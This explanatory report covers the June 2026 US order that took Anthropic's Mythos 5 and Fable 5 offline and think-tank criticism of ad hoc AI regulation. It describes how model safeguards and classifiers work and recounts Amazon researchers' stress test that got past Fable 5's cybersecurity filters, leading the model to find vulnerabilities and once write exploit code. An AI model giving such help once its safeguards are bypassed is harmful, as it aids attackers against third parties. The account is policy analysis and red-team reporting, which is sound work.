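# R Street's June 2026 warning about ad hoc AI regulation after the Mythos takedown

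## How Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were taken offline in June 2026

In June 2026, scholars at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warned that the United States had begun to regulate artificial intelligence case by case, without rules known in advance. They were responding to a June 12 order in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, that it needed a government license before any foreign national could have access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models that evening for all customers worldwide, including Americans. The government eased the order after two weeks and withdrew it on June 30. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the order was the first time Washington had explicitly stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model.

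### The two models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) adds that such models are general-purpose, meaning that developers train them on large datasets and people use them for many tasks. That generality creates the problem here, because a model that reads code well enough to repair software can also find its security flaws, and anyone who learns of a flaw can either patch it or use it to break in.

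Anthropic first described a model with this ability on April 7, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools. The program's stated long-term aim was to let ordinary users have models of this class once Anthropic had safeguards it trusted.

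A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it declines certain requests. Others are separate from the model, and the most important here are classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those that look harmful. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, often by wording the request in an unusual way. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

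On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. Its launch post said that the two share the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead, and Fable 5 users were told of the switch. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to catch some harmless requests as well, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards, and at first only organizations that already had Mythos Preview could use it.

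The two products differed in their filters and in which customers could use them. Somebody who got past all of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have something close to Mythos 5, which is why a jailbreak of the public Fable 5 could alarm officials who had gone along with the restricted Mythos 5. It is disputed whether the jailbreak that led to the order came anywhere near that.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

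A source close to Anthropic, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and had met no objection. A week before the launch, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were nonetheless bad. In February the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Access to Mythos was another source of friction. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on reporting by the Washington Post, describe a list of 111 trusted organizations that the administration had approved for access, and about 50 more that Anthropic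 added later. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also write that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If that is right, the jailbreak gave the government an occasion to impose controls that part of it already wanted.

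Amazon researchers found the jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, while stress-testing the model, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. Herrera and Nolan attributed this account to two sources familiar with Amazon. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

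Two accounts of Friday, June 12 give very different impressions of how much warning Anthropic had, though they could both be true. An administration official said the government had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The company did not take them down. It argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could do the same things.

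The 90 minutes would have run out at about 2:30 p.m. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived nearly three hours later, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models remained available.

The order dates from June 12, though some commentary gives June 13, the Saturday on which much of the press coverage ran. Anthropic's statement is dated June 12, and so is the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Four House members, two from each party, gave the same date in their letter to Lutnick the following week, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration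 Regulations* (2026).

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these limits for most civilian technology in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, effective immediately and without first proposing a rule for public comment. Lutnick's letter imposed a requirement of this kind.

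It required a license for supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Those are two separate conditions, and the second did the damage. It rests on the idea of a deemed export: under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) gives the definition of a foreign person, which takes in every individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. (Whether a person who types a question into a model over the internet has received an export at all is a contested point of law.)

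Anthropic could have met the first condition by blocking connections to Fable 5 from abroad, and it was already keeping the model from foreign adversaries. But a block would still have let in a German engineer working in Chicago or an Indian student in Boston, and answering either of them could have breached the order. To meet the second condition, Anthropic needed to know the citizenship and residence status of every user. By its own count it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it did not have that information. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The order was already in force and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic shut the model off for everyone.

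The public parts of the letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone, and it is hard to see what else would have complied by that evening. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have asked customers for proof of citizenship or had employers vouch for their staff.

Anthropic had vetted the organizations that used Mythos 5, but a bank or software company that passes such vetting still employs foreign nationals. So does Anthropic, which noted that the directive covered its own foreign employees. Read literally, the directive barred some of the people who build and repair the models from using them.

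### Two weeks of talks and a staged return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 23, one customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the federal government. The firm argued that the restrictions were causing it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

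Lutnick first eased the restrictions on Friday, June 26, in a second letter to Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the license requirement for the approved organizations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", as well as for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

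The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could name the organizations that would have it, which is impossible for a product sold to the general public. On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of partners that the government had approved. That restriction came from a White House request rather than an export control letter.

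On Tuesday, June 30, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on July 1, after nearly three weeks offline. It had been available for just over three days before the shutdown. It returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than before. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations and was still working with the government on access for other partners, including those abroad.

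Anthropic kept the division between a public and a restricted version after the takedown. On September 1, it released the upgraded Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### What Anthropic and the Commerce Department have confirmed

Anthropic published a statement within hours, on June 12, giving the time of the letter, the scope of the order and the reason for the total shutdown. It said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, so it could give only its "understanding" that a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted the letter. By June 30 the company was more definite. It wrote that the directive came after the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities.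 In one case the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The Commerce Department was slower to comment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that the department had sent the letter. When Bloomberg obtained the text a few days later, a department spokesperson declined to comment. On June 26 another spokesman, Benno Kass, said that the department had worked for two weeks to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Lutnick himself publicly acknowledged the order on June 30, in an X post reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, when he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

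Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest official account in July, when he appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

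The order's existence, date and scope are therefore well established, as are the dates on which the government eased and lifted it. The events of June 11 and the morning of June 12 are less certain. Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's report existed and that the order followed it, but accounts of the phone calls, the 90-minute deadline and the hours of persuasion come mostly from anonymous sources, most of whom had a side in the dispute.

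## What the R Street scholars argued

The warning comes from four short texts published between June 14 and June 16, 2026. When the first two came out, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for about two days and the Commerce Department had made no public announcement. The writers relied on press reports and Anthropic's statement, and this is evident in places.

### The writers and the four texts

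R Street Institute's *About R Street* describes the think tank's mission as supporting "free markets and limited, effective government". Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street in 2012. R Street takes no government money.

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow on R Street's technology team and earlier worked at the Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. He has long advocated "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without official approval, while the law deals with harms as they appear. Mark Dalton leads R Street's technology and cybersecurity work. According to R Street Institute's *Mark Dalton*, he was previously chief engineer for undersea warfare cybersecurity at a US Navy research center. Neil Chilson works outside R Street, as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute,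 which promotes emerging technologies. ITIF's *Neil Chilson* describes him as a lawyer and computer scientist who was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission.

Chilson and Thierer made the argument most fully in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), which they published on Substack on June 14. R Street published Dalton's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026) the same day. On June 15, Politico quoted Thierer in an article that R Street excerpted as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The news outlet The Hill covered the Substack post, and on June 16 R Street reposted part of that coverage as *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*.

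The Hill wrote that headline, and its article adds no argument of its own, but the post's last sentence does complain of an "ad-hoc and myopic approach to AI policy". People who dislike regulation were not the only ones to make this complaint that week. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, said that "things feel very ad hoc", according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

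Of the four texts, only the Substack post calls for Congress to legislate. Dalton asks more loosely for "frameworks that are durable and predictable", without saying who should build them. The proposal for a statute is therefore as much Chilson's as R Street's. Chilson was also the one who took the post to Congress, citing it in written testimony for a House hearing on June 30, the day the Commerce Department withdrew the controls (Chilson 2026).

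### Three years of opposition to an "FDA for AI"

Under a licensing regime for AI, a company would need government approval before releasing a model. People often call this an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them in the United States.

Thierer and Chilson argued against the idea in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They said that judging an AI system that drives a truck takes different knowledge from judging one that recommends music, and that dozens of existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. An agency in charge of every use of AI would have to regulate the whole economy, and they feared it would become a "shadow legislator". They also expected regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Firms that helped write the first rules could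 use them to raise their rivals' costs. Thierer and Chilson preferred to let existing agencies fill particular gaps, and noted that several of them, including the FDA, can already recall unsafe products.

They have kept to this outlook under both parties. Thierer (2024) testified during the Biden administration at a House hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". In May 2025, with Trump in office, he told another House subcommittee that personal computing and the internet had succeeded in America because they were "born free". He asked Congress for a moratorium on state and local AI rules, and argued that existing law on defective products, deception and civil rights could deal with most harms. By September 2025 he said Congress needed to "act promptly" on a national policy framework, according to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*. A year later he and a colleague, Nicholas Thielman,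 attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

Thierer had already asked Congress for a federal framework in 2025, mainly to hold back the states. When he asked again in June 2026, after the takedown, he wanted it to restrain the president's own officials.

A remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, brought the FDA back into the debate in the spring of 2026. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) reports that Hassett said the administration was studying an executive order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon softened this by promising to empower innovators rather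 than bureaucracy.

Chilson and Thierer welcomed the retreat but still answered Hassett in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026). Their main example is the beta blocker, a heart drug. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that delays to propranolol and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. They argued that the agency errs toward delay because officials are blamed when an approved drug hurts someone, while few people notice the patients who died waiting. They thought AI would fare worse, since a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market and an AI model is often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. They added that startups, unlike big companies, cannot afford the paperwork. They also thought an approval rule for software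 that generates speech looked like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which the First Amendment rarely allows.

Chilson and Thierer accepted that the government could support voluntary testing, help develop standards, share information and provide "rapid response to concrete threats". The last item complicates their later argument, because the Commerce Department could have described its June 12 letter the same way. They had also accepted in 2023 that agencies may recall unsafe products, so their complaint has to be about how the government pulled a model off the market, not merely that it did.

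### The argument of the Substack post

The post is a quick piece of commentary and does not number its steps. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Officials forced Anthropic to take down a product that millions of people were using, for reasons they did not publish.
2. All software, AI models included, has flaws that need patching, so the same trigger could hit any lab.
3. Companies that cannot foresee such orders will delay new models, and the public will go without useful tools.
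4. The order sets a precedent that may help Anthropic to obtain the licensing regime it wants.

Chilson and Thierer conclude that Congress should create a statutory framework for frontier model safety, with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

The R Street scholars introduce the takedown by comparing what happened to Anthropic to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk, without giving a reason, in a world where milk accounted for "50% of last year’s stock market gains". They contrast this with the agency's usual red tape. A drug company waiting for approval knows that it needs approval, knows roughly what evidence the agency wants, and has no patients yet who depend on the drug. Milk drinkers and dairies would have no such warning, and they already depend on milk. That is why the post's title calls the order worse than an FDA for AI. The scholars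 had spent three years attacking licensing as slow, and they were now granting that a slow process with known steps at least lets a company plan.

The comparison exaggerates the scale. The stock market figure has no source and can only refer to the AI industry as a whole, whereas the order covered two models from one company. A closer comparison would be the FDA pulling one new brand of milk three days after it reached the shelves. But the scholars' point about warning and reasons would apply to a single brand too.

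Chilson and Thierer describe the reasons for the order as the "non-public, unexplained concerns of a few government officials". That was a fair description of what the public knew on June 14. Later that day, an unnamed senior official said the company's handling of the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An anonymous remark two days after the order falls well short of a published finding, but it does suggest that officials had a reason they were willing to give. Chilson and Thierer also speculate, without offering evidence, that cutting off everybody, Americans included, "may have been the government’s goal".

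They point out that every lab's model has flaws, so every lab is exposed if a single flaw is enough to bring down a model. Dalton's article contains almost the same sentence, but he and Thierer are colleagues and the two texts came out on the same day, so this is hardly independent support. Both texts also treat a jailbreak as an ordinary software bug, but a flaw in a web browser mostly endangers its users, while a hole in Fable 5's safeguards could help an attacker harm people who have never used Fable 5. How much this difference matters depends on how much the particular jailbreak unlocked, and neither text has evidence of its own on that.

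The post's prediction of delay is its least supported claim. Chilson and Thierer write that "continued arbitrary, unexplained deployment" of export controls "will make companies slow-walk new models", but they name no company that had held a model back and no earlier episode in which companies did so. Their beta blocker history is weak support because it concerns delay by an agency that insists on approving products first, while they now predict delay by companies afraid of an order they cannot foresee. The mechanism is plausible, since a developer that does not know what will trigger an order cannot test for it before launch and may wait. But the prediction depends on the government continuing to act this way, so one order that lasted 18 days is a weak test of it.

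The case for Congress setting clear rules doesn't depend on the remaining premise, which is about Anthropic. Chilson and Thierer seem to have included it for readers who were enjoying the company's misfortune, and they say there were many. They share some of that feeling. They think no firm has done more to "whip up a panic" about frontier models, and they quote David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his first reaction on X, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Thierer likewise said Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but he still considered the order a significant escalation.

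The R Street scholars say that the order may be "a partial win" for Anthropic because the government has now shown that it can block a model and demand a license. They expect the company to propose pre-release licensing as the sensible replacement once the export controls prove unworkable. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's call, only days earlier, for governments "to block or deter the deployment" of models that carry a significant risk of catastrophe. Just Security describes a June 10 proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. This shows that Anthropic wanted binding rules, but not that it welcomed losing its newest product. The scholars also express different levels of confidence within the same paragraph, starting with "plausible" and "may" and ending with "no doubt".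 They were right that the export controls would not last.

Their conclusion is a few sentences long. They do not say which models a statute should cover, which agency should apply it, or what an official would have to find before taking a model down. Their earlier writing indicates that they would reject pre-release approval and a new AI regulator. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* repeats Thierer's line that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" and "does not need a Department of AI now". That leaves many questions unanswered, including whether existing agencies would get the power to recall models and on what terms.

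The demand for civilian control is also odd here. Chilson and Thierer believe the administration has come to treat AI "like a weapon", and they want to keep what they call the military-industrial complex from taking over the process. But the June 12 letter came from the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, and was signed by its secretary. Security agencies may have pushed for it behind the scenes, but a law that only put civilians in charge would not have prevented the order. Preventing it would depend on the standards and procedures that the post leaves undefined.

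### What Dalton adds

Dalton asks whether an export control can work at all on a product like Fable 5, a question the Substack post mentions only in passing. He explains that officials police controlled hardware by tracking serial numbers, checking that storage is secure, and visiting buyers to confirm that the item is where it should be and is being used as promised. When a model runs on its maker's servers, the customer has no item for officials to track or inspect. The company sees the customer's email address, registration form and internet address, and the customer can disguise the internet address with a virtual private network, a cheap service that routes traffic through another country. As Dalton reads it, the directive also did not stop an American from putting questions to the model and forwarding the answers abroad.

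Dalton concludes that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". That claim is too strong, because US export rules have long covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and a deemed export involves no shipment. This does not undermine his narrower point that the usual ways of checking compliance do not fit a service like Fable 5.

He also anticipates the defense that the order merely extended the arms-trade rules known as ITAR or the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. He replies that ITAR covers weapons and related technical data, and that the banking checks come from a law against money laundering. Both statements are correct, but they do not show that the order lacked a legal basis, because the Commerce Department relied on separate rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial technology.

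Dalton's other main addition is that the government applied its rule to only one firm. He writes that the same jailbreak technique worked on other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the government put no controls on those. If security were the real concern, he would expect the government to treat similar models alike. He gives no test results for the comparison, and his description of the jailbreak relies on Anthropic's account and on one unnamed researcher who thought Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI". He also writes that Mythos was jailbroken, although Anthropic had named Fable 5. The claim that the government singled Anthropic out has better support. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. It also quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth,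 who greeted the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

Dalton considers the order in light of this history. He writes that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was the first for an American company, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court when the letter arrived. Dalton only calls Anthropic a "disfavored firm", but Thierer went further in the Politico remarks the next day, saying that the administration's priorities had "somewhat apparently shifted to first and foremost taking down Anthropic". The Substack post makes no such claim about motive, and Thierer's only support for it in the remarks was the order and its timing. He worried more generally that "politically unfavored actors" could find themselves pulling models off the world market late on a Friday.

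Both men saw a conflict with the June 2 executive order. Thierer said that the order's voluntary vetting was now "not voluntary at all". Dalton recounts that the president dropped a planned 90-day review window after industry objected, settled on 30 days, and signed a text that "explicitly bars" mandatory licensing. In Dalton's view, the Commerce Department imposed such licensing ten days later, with less process than the voluntary scheme. Cato Institute (2026) describes the text a little differently, as an instruction not to interpret the order as a licensing regime. On that reading, the order disclaims one power without forbidding officials to use another, and the conflict is more about policy than law. Even so, a company that had read the June 2 order carefully would not have expected the June 12 letter.

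In closing, Dalton calls the takedown "an effective advertisement" for foreign governments to develop their own AI, because it showed that the United States could cut off American models at any time without giving a reason. He cites no government that had drawn this lesson, but some politicians already had. Just Security quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dalton also expects the order to remain "a standing policy tool" that this administration or any later one could use against any lab. Lutnick's withdrawal of the controls did not change that, because the department could still send another letter.

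## What makes a government decision ad hoc

The R Street scholars call the June 12 order "arbitrary", "unexplained" and "ad-hoc" almost interchangeably, without defining any of these words. Chilson and Thierer, in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, compare the threat of such orders to a sword over every lab, "with no indication when it might drop or why", and object that officials did not disclose their reasons. Dalton, writing for the R Street Institute, adds that the government acted "selectively" against one company, without notice and without having to show actual harm.

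There are thus four complaints: no standard known beforehand, no published reason, one firm singled out, and no set procedure. A right of appeal, which none of the texts mentions, also belongs under procedure because a company that cannot contest an order depends on the goodwill of whoever signed it.

In the strict sense, a government decision is ad hoc when officials settle a single case without standards or procedures that the company could have known beforehand. Unequal treatment and a failure to give reasons are better understood as signs of an ad hoc decision than as part of the definition. If officials give no reason, nobody outside can check whether they applied a standard, and if they treat similar firms differently, they probably didn't. But a clear standard may apply to only one firm if no other has built a model that meets it.

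A simple test is whether a lawyer at Anthropic could have learned from published material on June 8, the day before Fable 5 came out, what finding would make the government pull the model and what would get it back. If so, the order was not ad hoc, even if it was unwelcome. The answer will usually be a matter of degree, because no rulebook covers everything.

Under this definition, speed doesn't make an order ad hoc. Dalton includes the hour, "5:21 p.m. on a Friday", in his list of faults, but a food agency may also pull a contaminated product on a Friday evening, and food companies know that contamination is a ground for a recall. An emergency order can come without warning and still rest on known grounds, with a hearing afterwards.

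### Discretion, strictness and retaliation

Executive discretion is the freedom a law leaves officials to decide when and how to act, and officials can act ad hoc without exceeding it. Even if a court decided that the Commerce Department's power to act by letter covers online use of a model, R Street's complaint would still apply. Officials could use the same power predictably by publishing guidelines and following them. An agency could also act unlawfully without acting ad hoc, by writing a detailed rulebook that Congress never authorized.

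A strict decision isn't necessarily ad hoc. An "FDA for AI" would be strict, but companies would know its steps. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball, main author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, combines complaints about strictness and ad hoc decisions. He writes that the United States went within weeks from an "implausibly laissez-faire" system to an "incomprehensibly strict" one. Companies can plan around a government that has always been strict, but such a sudden change makes planning impossible.

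Whether a decision is retaliatory depends on its motive, and the clearest example is Anthropic's February dispute with the Pentagon over military use of the company's models. During the dispute, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the label on August 27. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin found the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and, separately, had denied it the process the Fifth Amendment requires before a penalty.

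The first finding is about officials' motive and the second is about their procedure. Officials could give notice and hold a hearing even if they intended to punish, and they could improvise in good faith. Lin's ruling also doesn't establish the motive for the June 12 order, because a different department issued that order under a different law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group that had backed Anthropic in the Pentagon case, wrote on June 18 that export controls might be "another attempt to punish Anthropic or simply a misguided security measure", and it objected to them in either case.

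### Five decisions compared

In the spring and early summer of 2026, the government made or announced five quite different decisions about frontier models, all of which critics have called ad hoc or improvised.

| Decision | Standard known beforehand | Reason made public | Firms covered | Procedure set beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring request on Mythos | No | Only through the press | Anthropic | No |
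| June 2 voluntary review | Partly; the threshold is classified | Yes | Any developer that takes part | Yes, before release only |
| June 12 order | No | A general risk, in an unpublished letter | Anthropic | A license application, after the fact |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | No | Partly, through OpenAI and an unnamed source | OpenAI | No |
| End of the controls | No | Conditions, but no criteria | Anthropic | No |

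In the spring, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House asked the company not to extend access to more organizations, the Wall Street Journal reported. The AI newsletter Transformer discussed the request in *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seem to have worried that the model's hacking abilities could reach people who would misuse them, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. These concerns would call for quite different rules, since the second is about the government's own access as a large customer.

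Nobody had said beforehand how many organizations were too many. The request also had no legal force, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, though that would have worsened its already bad relationship with the government. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The request was mild, but it was about as ad hoc as government action gets. As far as the report shows, only Anthropic received the request, but that is weak evidence that the government had singled it out, because Anthropic had announced the model that caused the alarm and had itself decided to restrict it.

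### The June 2 review, step by step

Trump's June 2 executive order was meant to replace improvisation with a process, but the White House handled the order itself erratically. According to Lawfare, it invited the heads of the leading labs to a signing in May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Twelve days later he signed the version with the 30-day window.

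The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. They set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models are over it.
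2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore run until the release to trusted partners, although EFF and others have described them as running until the public release. The order has no step at which the government approves or refuses a model. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also has no step for a model already on sale, which was the situation ten days later.

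By the definition above, the review is only partly ad hoc. It is open to all developers and sets out a sequence they can read in advance. The threshold is the ad hoc part. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company can learn whether its model is over the threshold but cannot work it out beforehand.

The secrecy continued after the agencies had drafted a framework. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 but would not publish it. A critic quoted in the article objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. The companies that were briefed knew what was in the draft, but a startup that was left out had no more guidance than it had in June.

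Two clauses near the end of the order matter more to R Street's argument than the scholars noticed. One preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes the Commerce Department's export control power. The other prevents the order from creating any right enforceable against the government. The clauses confirm that the conflict Dalton saw between the June 2 and June 12 orders is one of policy rather than law.

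### The June 12 order

On June 8, no published rule specified which jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model such as Fable 5, and the voluntary review had been set out in writing but not put into practice. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that governments still had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

The government's conditions for letting the models return also changed during the talks. According to Lau and colleagues, White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Two weeks later, the government accepted a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon had found, and some promises about future conduct. Ball said that the administration's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He was about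 to take a job at OpenAI, which had its own difficulties with those requirements, but the change in the demand on Anthropic supports his claim. That change is better evidence for the ad hoc charge than anything in the R Street texts, which were published too early to include it.

The order was only partly explained. Bloomberg, carried by News Times, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, but Reuters reported that he did name a danger, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Lutnick was relying on laws about civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, so the danger he named was close to a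 restatement of the legal condition. Anthropic learned what kind of harm the government had in mind, but not what anyone had found in Fable 5, so it had nothing specific to rebut or repair.

Anthropic had some procedure available, since it could apply for an individual license, but the license requirement was already in force and would last "until further notice". Four House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether his department had first followed a statutory interagency and public notice process, according to the U.S. House text of their letter. Kessler later testified that no other department had reviewed the department's letter and that none needed to, which partly answers their question. It also means that nobody outside the Commerce Department had a formal chance to object.

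Whether the government singled out Anthropic depends on which problem it was addressing. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. If the problem was the jailbreak's output, the government treated similar cases differently. If the problem was the stronger model behind Fable 5's filters, no other company was selling a comparable product to the public, and a rule applied to everyone might still have affected only Anthropic. Officials never said which problem they meant, so outsiders cannot prove that the decision was unfair, and officials cannot easily defend it as fair.

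### The limits on GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks later, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), no American company had received such a request before launching a model. An unnamed source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and said, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber."

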